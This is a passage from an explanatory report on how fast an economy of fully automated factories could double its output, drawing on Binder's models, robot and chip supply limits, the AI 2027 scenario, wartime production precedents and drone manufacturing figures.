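That would require the crews to start on time. A more detailed version of the model gives each industry its own lag and assumes no regulatory delays, which only governments could remove.

### Ore, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits first. Binder tests how much this matters by raising the amount of equipment mining needs per tonne and recalculating the growth rate. Copper worries him most. The ore mined in 1900 was about 2 per cent copper, compared with about 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy five times as large would need roughly five times the total extracted so far. Ore grades would fall to about 0.25 per cent, and each tonne of copper would require twice as much mining equipment.

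Even so, metals hardly affect the result. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year, because mining is about 1 per cent of output. Iron, which matters more for machinery, is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. The estimates' weakness is that they stop at an economy ten times today's size, which annual doubling would reach in a little over three years. At about that size, the copper content of ore approaches 0.1 per cent. Below that level, the metal is no longer in separate mineral grains and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy, so manufacturers would have to switch materials quickly.

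Oil is a more serious constraint. People have already used about half of the roughly 3,100 billion recoverable barrels, and Binder estimates that a third of that went into building the present capital stock. Doubling the economy would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Reaching five times its present size would take at least 2,500 billion, and only about 1,500 billion remain. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal far longer, but burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

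An economy could instead run on electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants, but these need more capital than fossil fuels for the same energy. At costs projected for 2030 and emergency utilisation, the growth rate before construction lags falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The lag formula reduces the solar economy's growth rate to about 0.40 a year, which means it would double in about 21 months. Even this estimate may be too high, because four hours of storage would not keep factories running through the night.

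Binder doubles fossil-fuel costs in his main estimate to account for a switch to cleaner power, but this lowers growth only to 0.70, well above what he finds when he calculates growth with solar and nuclear power explicitly. The 14-month doubling time is therefore best read as applying to an economy that keeps burning mostly fossil fuels. For an economy that doesn't, Binder gives a doubling time closer to two years than one.

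### Who would buy it all?

The calculation so far leaves nothing for people to consume. In the two-industry economy, if households took half of the 80 new machines each year, perhaps as cars and kitchen robots, 40 would remain. Ten of those would replace worn-out machines, so growth would fall to 30 per cent and the doubling time would rise to over two years. If households took four-fifths, growth would be only 6 per cent. Consumption cuts growth by a larger proportion than the share of output it takes, because the same number of worn-out machines must still be replaced from what remains.

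How much people would save is hard to predict. Economists often use a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, g = (r − ρ)/η, where g is the economy's growth rate, r is the growth rate if nobody consumed anything, ρ is how strongly people prefer having things sooner, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If ρ is small, people reinvest about 1/η of net output. Estimates of η run from 1 to 2, which implies reinvesting between half and nearly all of it. Ramsey's model has one planner choosing for everybody, but Binder argues that competition would push reinvestment up. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, and one of them reinvested only half, the other would be more than twice as large as it after two years.

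A more basic objection is that nobody would want so much output. In a discussion of monthly doubling on Econlib (2008), a reader asked how the world's population could double its spending within a month, and how the poorest billions would earn the money. The economist Arnold Kling replied that the doubling referred to real goods, not spending. Binder likewise measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would collapse once machines made everything.

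That answers the part of the objection about money, but not the part about demand. In the fastest-growing economy, most of the buyers are factories. A steel mill buys robots and a robot maker buys steel, so output can grow without households buying more and more goods. But somebody has to own the factories and want more of them, and ordinary consumer demand could give owners a reason to expand only for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Three or four doublings would be nearly enough if all output went to that purpose. People would then want new things, from custom-built mansions to round-the-clock personal care. Governments might also want more factories to keep up with their rivals, and that demand has no obvious upper limit. The objection therefore gives little reason to expect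 slow growth in the first few years after full automation, but it gives a better reason to doubt that private consumers would keep output doubling for decades.

### Two rougher estimates, and how likely any of this is

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar doubling time by simpler routes in *The industrial explosion*. Their preferred estimate compares factories' output with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about 48 per cent of their physical capital, so replacing that capital would take about two years. If they reinvested their output along the way, their capital would double in about 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, and conclude that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

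Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A robot that worked day and night as well as the best workers might do $240,000 worth of work a year and cost $100,000, which gives a payback time of five months. But that price spreads the cost of the robot maker's factory over many years. If the factory also had to double within a year, a building normally paid off over ten years would have to pay for itself in one. Rushing construction would also cost extra. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI engineering brings it back down to about one. They put less weight on this method, and their estimate for the real world, as opposed to the hypothetical case, is "a few years".

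MacAskill and Moorhouse use the payback method in their Forethought paper and suggest that robots might multiply even faster than they pay for themselves, because outside investors would fund more production. That could well happen while robot makers are a small part of the economy and can outbid other buyers for machinery, but the whole economy can't grow this way because it has no one else to buy machines from.

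The two methods agree on roughly a year, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is limited evidence. Davidson and Hadshar credit the factory method to Binder and to Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's series. Both methods also start from the same kind of American accounts and assume full automation.

Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood." This is the main weakness of the whole approach, since input-output tables contain no information about whether robots will ever run a steel mill without help. Binder partly concedes the point. He writes that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen, which may be right, but he calls that a question about technology rather than economics.

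Evidence about how likely this is could come from the history of automation, which Jones and Tonetti used, or from early signs that full automation is near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* proposes measuring the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, throughout the supply chain. If $60,000 of the price of a $100,000 machine tool went to wages at the toolmaker, the steel mill and the mine, capital's share would be 40 per cent. Binder's calculation in effect assumes 100 per cent. A steady rise towards that level in machinery, metals and energy would suggest that machines were getting close to reproducing themselves without people.

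### Factories designed for robots

The estimates so far assume the production methods of 2017. Binder considers this assumption conservative because engineers designed those methods around human workers at human wages. In later work, he lets the methods change but uses only technology that exists or once existed. His central estimate there is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

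He is most confident in the gains from removing what exists only for people. A robot mine needs no lunches, payroll department or drivers' cabs, and an automated company needs few offices. With construction at the fastest speeds builders have demonstrated, this raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because by the end of its life the economy would be a billion times larger and the machine would contribute almost nothing to it. Better management would bring ordinary plants closer to the best ones, and cheap robots would make it worth using more labour and less machinery. Together these changes bring the rate to about 1.3. They are less certain than the first. For example, the limits on how flimsy each type of equipment could be are estimates by the AI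 model Claude and are not based on measurements.

Older production methods might also speed up growth. Over the past seven decades, American firms raised output per worker by buying more machinery, and the amount of machinery used per unit of output rose too. As a result, the growth rate the economy could reach if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers, which would suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment. When he lets each industry use the best methods from five different years, and adds some of the other changes, the rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8.

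Relying on solar power could cancel much of this gain. In one of Binder's calculations, an economy without the human facilities could grow at 1.15 a year on fossil fuels but only 0.48 on today's solar technology. He did not recalculate the effects of ore and oil depletion for the redesigned factories. Doubling every six months is therefore plausible for a while, but probably not with clean energy at today's costs.

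### Upper limits on speed

Faster growth would require better technology, especially better power plants. The *energy payback time* is how long a power system takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time, or 0.1 per day, even if it needs nothing else to grow. The payback time for large installations of today's silicon panels is about a year.

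Most of a silicon panel's mass is there to help it survive decades outdoors. Binder sketches an alternative that would only need to last a year. Robots would unroll a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre on the ground and staple it down. Including batteries made from iron ore and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. After he adds the factories, transport and construction delays, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month.

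This estimate is an upper bound on how fast one industry could copy itself, not a forecast. The film relies on a type of solar cell that no company makes at scale, and researchers have tested a key battery catalyst for hundreds of hours rather than a year. Binder also warns that robots and computer chips have longer supply chains than solar film and may take longer to reproduce.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast growth could become from experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to the total amount firms have made. In most of the industries they list, costs halve after cumulative production doubles between one and ten times, and for the economy as a whole this takes about three doublings. If robots that cost half as much multiply twice as fast, growth keeps accelerating. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next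 three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. In theory, the number of robots would become infinite within six years.

Physical limits would end this earlier. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots, each using as much energy as a human body. That is about 12,000 robots per person, and a billion times the number of humanoids built so far. Extrapolating the experience curves to that many robots gives a doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. The last result is absurd, which is a good reason to distrust the method so far outside the data. The method also leaves out other machines, such as furnaces and chip factories, which might improve more slowly.

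Davidson and Hadshar's comparison with fruit flies and rats gives a similar estimate of days or weeks. They chose animals with brains because a useful self-copying machine would eventually have to stop copying itself and build other things. They treat these speeds as an upper bound, but animals did not evolve to be the fastest possible factories, so engineers might do better.

Automated factories might also grow much more slowly than fruit flies. A fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, whereas an automated industrial base would have to start from rock, air and sunlight. Algae live on little more than light, water and minerals, and the fastest double in a couple of hours, but they can't carry electricity over long distances or support heavy structures, as parts of an industrial base must.

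## How long the changeover from today's economy would take

Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, so even with perfect robots it would need several years to reach the growth rates Binder calculates.

### Why growth would start slowly

Machinery is only a tiny part of American output. If labour became free tomorrow, hospitals and restaurants could have all the help they wanted, but only the few factories that already make lathes could make more, and they would first have to make more for their own use.

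The economy that makes only machines and energy grows fastest with four-fifths of its machines in machine shops. Suppose only 5 of its 100 machines are in shops, and the 95 in power plants cannot do anything else. All new machines go to the shops, where the number of machines grows at 90 per cent a year, net of wear, while the power plants slowly wear out. After a year the economy has only 98 machines. It needs 3.7 years to reach 200, but only about one more year to reach 400, because by then it has the right mix.

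### Starting with outside investment

Binder first considers investors who build an automated sector alongside the existing economy. The sector buys its first machines from outside and reinvests everything it makes. Let K be its capital, g the rate at which it can grow by itself, Y the yearly output of the old economy and s the share of Y that outsiders invest in the new sector. Then

dK/dt = gK + sY

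The first term is what the sector builds for itself and the second is what it receives. If it starts with nothing and Y stays constant,

K(t) = (sY/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output requires κ dollars of capital, this happens when K = κY, which gives a time of

T = (1/g)·ln(1 + gκ/s)

Suppose the old economy produces $30 trillion a year, roughly as much as the United States, and invests 13 per cent of it, or $3.9 trillion, in the new sector. Let g be 0.60 a year and κ be 3, so that the new sector needs $90 trillion of capital. It has $5 trillion after one year, $15 trillion after two, $33 trillion after three and $65 trillion after four, and reaches $90 trillion after four and a half years. By then the old economy has invested less than $18 trillion, and the new sector has built the other four-fifths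 of its capital itself.

Binder treats 13 per cent as a rough upper limit. Americans invest about that share of output in physical capital, including housing, and most of what the rest of the economy makes would be no use to a factory. The table shows how many years total output takes to double at other percentages, with κ held at 3.

| Share of output invested | g = 0.30 | g = 0.60 | g = 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
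| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

The length of the changeover depends much more on the sector's own growth rate than on the amount of outside investment. At a growth rate of 0.60, a government that blocked nine-tenths of that investment would delay the doubling by less than four years.

The formula assumes that investors can buy whatever the new sector needs. But an economy that builds many houses and few lathes cannot supply $3.9 trillion of factory equipment in the first year, however much investors offer.

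### Binder's model of 71 industries

Binder's fuller model accounts for this by following 71 American industries separately. A version with all 398 took too long to solve. Each industry can produce only as much as its equipment allows, and an imaginary planner decides which ones to expand. The model assumes that household consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today.

Economists have proved that a planner with enough time should first move to the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the desired product only near the end. Under this result, called the turnpike theorem, the choice of final product has little effect on the early stages. Drivers on a long journey do something similar when they go out of their way to use a motorway.

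Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every other industry needs energy. Machinery and metals can double within months, since they start small and can draw resources from elsewhere. Utilities are already a large industry and need a lot of equipment, so they expand more slowly than the other important industries. The table shows how many years after full automation their output reaches each level.

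| Assumptions | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present working hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost, present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost, emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Paying for robots and computing delays the first doubling by only a couple of months, while running equipment longer hours brings it forward by almost two years. In the last row, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third 1.1, close to the economy's maximum speed.

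These figures assume that new plants start work immediately and that households never consume more than they do now. The second assumption becomes less realistic as output grows. By the fourth year the economy would be saving nearly 90 per cent of what it made, which Binder doubts any real economy would do. He therefore adds construction lags and limits the share of output that the economy can save. The results for emergency utilisation are:

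| Largest share of output saved | Construction lag | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 more years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 more years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 more years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 more years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 more years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Saving more than about 70 per cent would not speed it up, because the industries that make equipment could not expand any faster.

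His lags for electricity look too short. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, new generating capacity typically takes several years to build, large transformers take two to four years to arrive, and high-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more. Much of that time goes on permits, lawsuits and waiting lists, so these figures overstate how long machines would need to do the work. But if every industry ordered transformers at once, the waiting lists would get longer at first. The model might not show such a shortage because it groups transformers with other electrical equipment, including household appliances. Six or seven years is therefore a safer estimate for the first doubling, at least in countries that keep their present planning rules.

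The starting point is also uncertain. The model begins with a mature automated economy, but real investors would take time to react, and the first robot crews would still be learning to build. However, the economy might already have shifted towards machinery and automation by the time AGI could run every factory.

### How many robots the changeover needs

At emergency utilisation and $30,000 per robot, Binder's model has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. After that their number doubles about once a year. The supply of robots doesn't limit growth in the model, because robot factories are a small part of the economy and are easier to multiply than power stations.

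Actual production is tiny by comparison. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly 300 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). About 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the year, about three times as many as in 2025.

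Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 for the first half of the year, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. Different definitions of a humanoid robot may explain some of the difference. Unitree, for example, objects to counting robots with wheels instead of legs, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

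Only 12.8 per cent of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count for the first half, or about 2,800 robots, went into manufacturing, El Diario Web reports. A third went into entertainment and 27 per cent into research and collecting training data. Counterpoint expects clearer growth in factories and warehouses in the first half of 2027, ITHome reports.

Ordinary industrial robots are far more common, but their numbers are growing slowly. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, according to the industry federation IFR (2026). At that rate, yearly installations would take more than six years to double. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports that American factories installed only 38,000 of these, and IFR estimates that China installed about ten times as many.

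### What could limit robot production

In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière ask how fast output could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They suppose this happens at the end of 2027 and that demand is then nearly unlimited. In their scenario, human engineers and workers run the expansion, and robots do not help build other robots.

Most parts for a million humanoids would be easy to supply. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than a thousandth of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and reducers exchange some of that speed for the force needed to lift a limb. In the design that Denain and Rivière examine, each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and factories make about 3 million of those a year. Even if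 robot makers bought all of them, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year.

Gear makers could expand fairly quickly, since their work requires micrometre precision but no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think that under such demand they could increase output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, which would supply enough reducers for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Their overall forecast for the end of 2030 is lower because factories would also take time to open. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

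Binder finds these figures broadly comparable with his own, but that is true only of the higher ones. If output climbed steadily to 10 million a year after three years and then doubled in the fourth, the world would have about 22 million humanoids after four years, close to Binder's 20 million. If output reached only 3 million a year and then doubled, the total would be about 7 million.

The comparison is also generous because Binder's robots are all in the United States, whereas Denain and Rivière estimate production for the whole world. The five largest suppliers of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 were all Chinese, with 86 per cent of shipments. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) reports that in late July the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and related parts. To match Binder's schedule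 without Chinese suppliers, America would have to build up its own production of gears and motors as well as its robot factories. But many of the robots could be simpler than humanoids, and the first ones could help make the rest, which Denain and Rivière leave out.

### Whether advanced chips would be the bottleneck

Robots also need computing power, and some of Binder's readers expect advanced chips to limit the expansion more than gears or electricity would. One argued that chipmaking is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to obtain, that extra money might not be enough to double output every year. The shortage might appear only after several doublings, but it could come sooner, since the same reader thought chips might soon limit AI itself more than energy or finance would.

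Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. An economy can therefore afford to build chip factories well ahead of demand. If a factory took three years to build and the economy doubled every year, companies would have to start building eight times as much capacity as they currently needed. That would be expensive for a large industry but manageable for a small one. Binder also expects the computing needed for a given task to keep getting cheaper. He acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail, and that one of his broad industry categories could conceal a shortage.

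His reply works better for an economy that is already growing fast than for the first few years. Starting eight times as much capacity requires eight times as many chipmaking machines, and only one company makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Another reader suggested that production of older types of chip would be much easier to expand. Those could be used in motors and sensors, but the AI directing the robots would probably run on advanced chips.

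Theuration of the changeover depends heavily on how much computing each robot needs. If a robot needs as much as Carlsmith's central estimate for matching a human brain, a server with eight advanced chips can run about 30 robots, so 20 million robots would need about 5 million chips. If each robot needed a hundred times as much, which is still within Carlsmith's range, they would need 500 million. Chips would then almost certainly delay the changeover, even though a chip factory costs little compared with the whole economy.

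### AI 2027's account of factory conversion

A superintelligence might avoid some of these delays by taking over existing factories. AI 2027, a fictional scenario intended as a forecast, describes this in two alternative endings.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the conversion of car factories to robot production begins in February 2028. The United States builds about a million cars a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that someone who bought and converted 10 per cent of the car factories "might be able to make 100,000 robots per month." OpenBrain, a fictional AI company worth $10 trillion by then, starts buying and converting factories. The scenario projects that output will reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year, including humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment.

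In the other ending, America and China build new factories in special economic zones, where AI plans production and directs the people who do much of the construction. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month.

An appendix to AI 2027 compares the changeover in its fictional scenario with the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks, and estimates that it would go about five times as fast. The main reason is better management, since almost a million superintelligences could direct workers through their phones and track every delivery with every supplier. The appendix calls the estimate a reasonable guess and stresses how uncertain it is.

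The scenario's initial output of 100,000 robots a month is reasonable. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make about as many humanoids per square foot as a car plant makes cars, so a tenth of the American car industry's floor space could eventually produce that many. Making a million a month would take all of it. The scenario does not explain how output rises tenfold within a few months, though some of the machines might be much smaller than cars and need less space.

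Parts would be in short supply even at the lower figure. If all 100,000 robots were humanoids, they would need more than twice as many planetary reducers as the world now makes.

### What happened in the Second World War

During the Second World War, Ford built B-24 bombers at its Willow Run factory in Michigan. Scott Alexander, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that Willow Run was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked Ford for a factory. He attributes this to nearly unlimited money, strong government support, talented managers, and Ford's experience in building and staffing factories. He suggests that superintelligence might do the same in one year, but says he is sceptical of this.

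Willow Run was a new plant, so it is better evidence of how fast a car company can learn to make something else than of how fast a car line can be converted. Construction began in the spring of 1941, and the first bomber came off the line about a year and a half later, in September 1942. Reaching one bomber an hour took roughly another year and a half. Ford had to make thousands of dies and fixtures for the aircraft and alter some of them whenever the military changed the design. It also had to find and train more than 40,000 workers. Millions of Americans were still unemployed in 1940, and many women took factory jobs during the war.

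Labour would be less of an obstacle for robot makers. Denain and Rivière estimate that 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Most of the jobs would need little training, and companies could easily recruit that many people if AI had already taken over much office work.

Preparing a plant is also faster now. Denain and Rivière report that Ford converted a factory in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Tesla switched a line from cars to humanoid robots in about five and a half months, without help from superintelligence. The last Model S and Model X left its plant in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and on 21 October the company announced that production of its Optimus robot had begun there, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició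 la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

Tesla will take much longer to reach full output. It has not said how many robots the line has made, and the first ones are going to an internal training programme. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That would be about 20 months after the last cars. Musk had told analysts that "there is no existing supply chain" for the robot, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Its hands are the hardest part to make. An Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier determines how many robots Tesla can finish, according to a report on Musk's October call with investors (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 2026).

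Willow Run and Fremont both made their first product long before they reached full output. A superintelligence could probably shorten that delay by finding design faults before anyone cut metal, or by choosing a simpler robot with fewer gears. But it would still need more gear factories, and those would need more of the machine tools that are scarce in Binder's model.

Figures for whole industries give another way to judge the scenario. Denain and Rivière collected growth rates from before and after sudden surges in demand:

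| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

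Even at its rapid pace, synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a full industry.

The world now makes about 55,000 industrial and humanoid robots a month. To reach a million a month by mid-2028, output would have to double about every five months from late 2026, as fast as in the quickest wartime expansions. If the surge began in February 2028, as in AI 2027, output would have to double about once a month. At the fastest wartime rates, reaching a million a month would take about two years for robots of all kinds and three and a half for humanoids alone. Superintelligent management might shorten that, but a few months seems too short for so many suppliers to expand together.

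A faster conversion would also do little to increase the supply of electricity. Binder tested letting the planner dismantle about $50 trillion worth of existing buildings and equipment and use the materials elsewhere. Even with no waste, utilities first doubled at most a few months earlier. People still need most of what exists, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building power stations. Robots could therefore become plentiful years before the economy as a whole had doubled.

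## Drones, weapons and the military value of factories

An industrial base that doubled every year could double its weapons output just as fast. Drone production is the closest current example of such fast growth. Ukraine could make only a few hundred drones a year when Russia invaded in 2022, and it now makes millions a year with human workers.

### How many drones each country makes

Most of them are *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target. Estimates of Ukraine's total output in 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the highest, which President Volodymyr Zelensky gave in a speech in July. The lowest comes from independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*. The Wall Street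 Journal gave a figure between these, summarised in Azernews' *Ukraine's defense industry nears production limits despite wartime expansion*, as did a Ukrainian serviceman in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*. Most figures for other countries come from AviationPros' *US Starts at ‘Basically Zero’ in Building Cheap Military Drones* and the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

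| Country | Number of drones | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 10 million a year | All types | Struck-Feshchenko |
| Ukraine | 8–9 million in 2026 | FPV drones only | UA.News |
| Ukraine | Over 7 million in 2026 | All types | Azernews |
| Ukraine | 5–6 million in 2026 | Aircraft and naval drones | TechRadar |
| Russia | 7.3 million in 2026 | Small expendable drones, as estimated by Ukrainian intelligence | AviationPros |
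| Russia | 5,800 a month, or about 70,000 a year | Long-range Geran attack drones, as estimated by Ukrainian intelligence in August | LB.ua |
| China | About 2 million a year | Mostly civilian drones for beginners | TechRadar |
| China | Up to 500,000 a month | What its factories could reach in a surge | AviationPros |
| United States | About 250,000 by the end of 2027 | Planned purchases under one Pentagon programme | AviationPros |

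The serviceman's figure for one type is higher than the Journal's for all types, so at least one is wrong. Zelensky's figure may be too high, since he wants allies to pay for more drones. The evidence supports only a rough range of 5 to 10 million.

The total number of drones a country makes is a poor measure of firepower if it combines different types. Russia makes about a hundred small drones for every Geran, a pilotless aircraft that dives into its target. But the jet-powered Geran-4 carries a warhead of at least 50 kilograms for 850 kilometres, while a small quadcopter might carry one kilogram. If every Geran carried 50 kilograms and every small drone carried one, Russia's small drones would carry only about twice as much explosive as its Gerans.

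Confusion over drone types also affects forecasts. In November 2026 the EU's defence commissioner passed on a Ukrainian forecast that Russia could use 20 million drones in 2027. The aviation expert Valeriy Romanenko called this "absolutely unrealistic" in Fakti.bg's *Expert forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*, but his own estimate of about 60,000 covers only jet-powered aircraft. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 10,000 long-range drones of all kinds a month. This is consistent with the order for more than 100,000 in the year described in Katola (2026), *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*. The monthly estimate is well above the 5,800 Gerans a month, perhaps because it includes decoys.

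The number of drones a country launches can also be a misleading guide to how many it makes. UNN's *Russia could increase the number of jet-powered "Shaheds" twelvefold in November* reports that, according to Ukraine's prime minister, Russia launched 530 jet-powered drones in August and could launch 6,500 in November. Production did not rise nearly as much. UNN's *Russia produces up to 3,000 jet-powered "Shaheds" every month* reports that it was already about 3,000 a month in August, and that a presidential adviser put it at up to 3,700 in late October. Russia had probably been saving drones for winter. But the adviser also said that wreckage often carried production dates only a week old, which suggests a small stockpile and makes 6,500 look too high.

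Even with these uncertainties, production has clearly grown fast. Russia went from experimental jet drones to making 3,000 a month in about two and a half years, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. Ukraine's output rose from 2.2 million drones in 2024 to over 7 million in 2026, according to the Journal's figures, doubling about every 14 months. Binder's fully automated economy would double at a similar pace, roughly once a year. Ukraine grew this fast without robots because drone making is a small industry that could hire workers from other industries and buy parts from China.

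### What has limited production

American drone makers have had orders but not enough parts. Eleven companies had four and a half months to deliver 22,320 FPV drones to the Pentagon. After more than five months they had delivered 13,440, and only three companies had finished, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips, sensors and navigation systems, caused by an American law that bars the military from using cheap Chinese ones. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the alternatives can cost up to ten times as much. The Pentagon placed the orders partly to encourage new suppliers, so the shortage may ease. It plans to buy about 60,000 more drones from the winners of a second competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top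 performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*).

The missing parts depend on materials that few countries process. A small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of neodymium magnet, and China makes about 90 per cent of the world's supply of these magnets, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. China also processes two-thirds of the lithium and over 70 per cent of the graphite used in batteries. The chips in infrared sensors come from a handful of Western plants that would take years to expand. Ukraine has cut the share of its drones that rely on Chinese parts from nearly all to about 38 per cent, according to CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* explains that the remaining Chinese parts are hard to replace at the necessary scale and cost.

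Larger drones also need carbon fibre, and producers cannot raise its output quickly. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports on leaked documents about one fibre plant in Tatarstan that could raise Russia's output of Geran-type drones by 78 per cent by 2029.

Ukraine is also short of money and people. Zelensky says the country could build many times more drones than it can pay for, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Is Capable of Producing More Drones Than It Has Funding For*. The government spreads its orders across more than 1,300 companies, which leaves even successful ones without enough money to expand. More money alone would not be enough. The Straits Times' *Shortage of engineers becomes a bottleneck for Ukraine’s defence tech* reports that firms able to find welders and assemblers still lack managers to run the production lines, and that accountants sometimes help to assemble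 drones before a deadline. Chemists who can make explosives are so scarce that recruiters effectively know all of them.

By September 2026 the US Army had issued 10,000 small attack drones and was issuing 30,000 more, enough for every squad, but it still had to train enough soldiers to fly them, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*.

AGI would remove the shortages of engineers, managers and pilots. Drones already need less steering. The Geran-4, for example, can recognise and follow a ground target by itself at the end of its flight. But AGI would not end shortages of magnets or carbon fibre until somebody had built the mines and plants to make them.

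### The case that automated factories would dominate

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in the essay series Situational Awareness (2024) that a country with a lead in superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. He attributes this advantage partly to new technology and partly to quantity, because multiplying robot factories could produce "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones."

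Building billions of small drones is more feasible than it sounds, because some models used in Ukraine cost several hundred dollars each. At $500 each, a billion drones would cost $500 billion, about 30 times the amount in the Pentagon's proposed budget for buying uncrewed systems. The Pentagon paid an average of $5,000 per drone in its first competition, and a billion at that price would cost $5 trillion.

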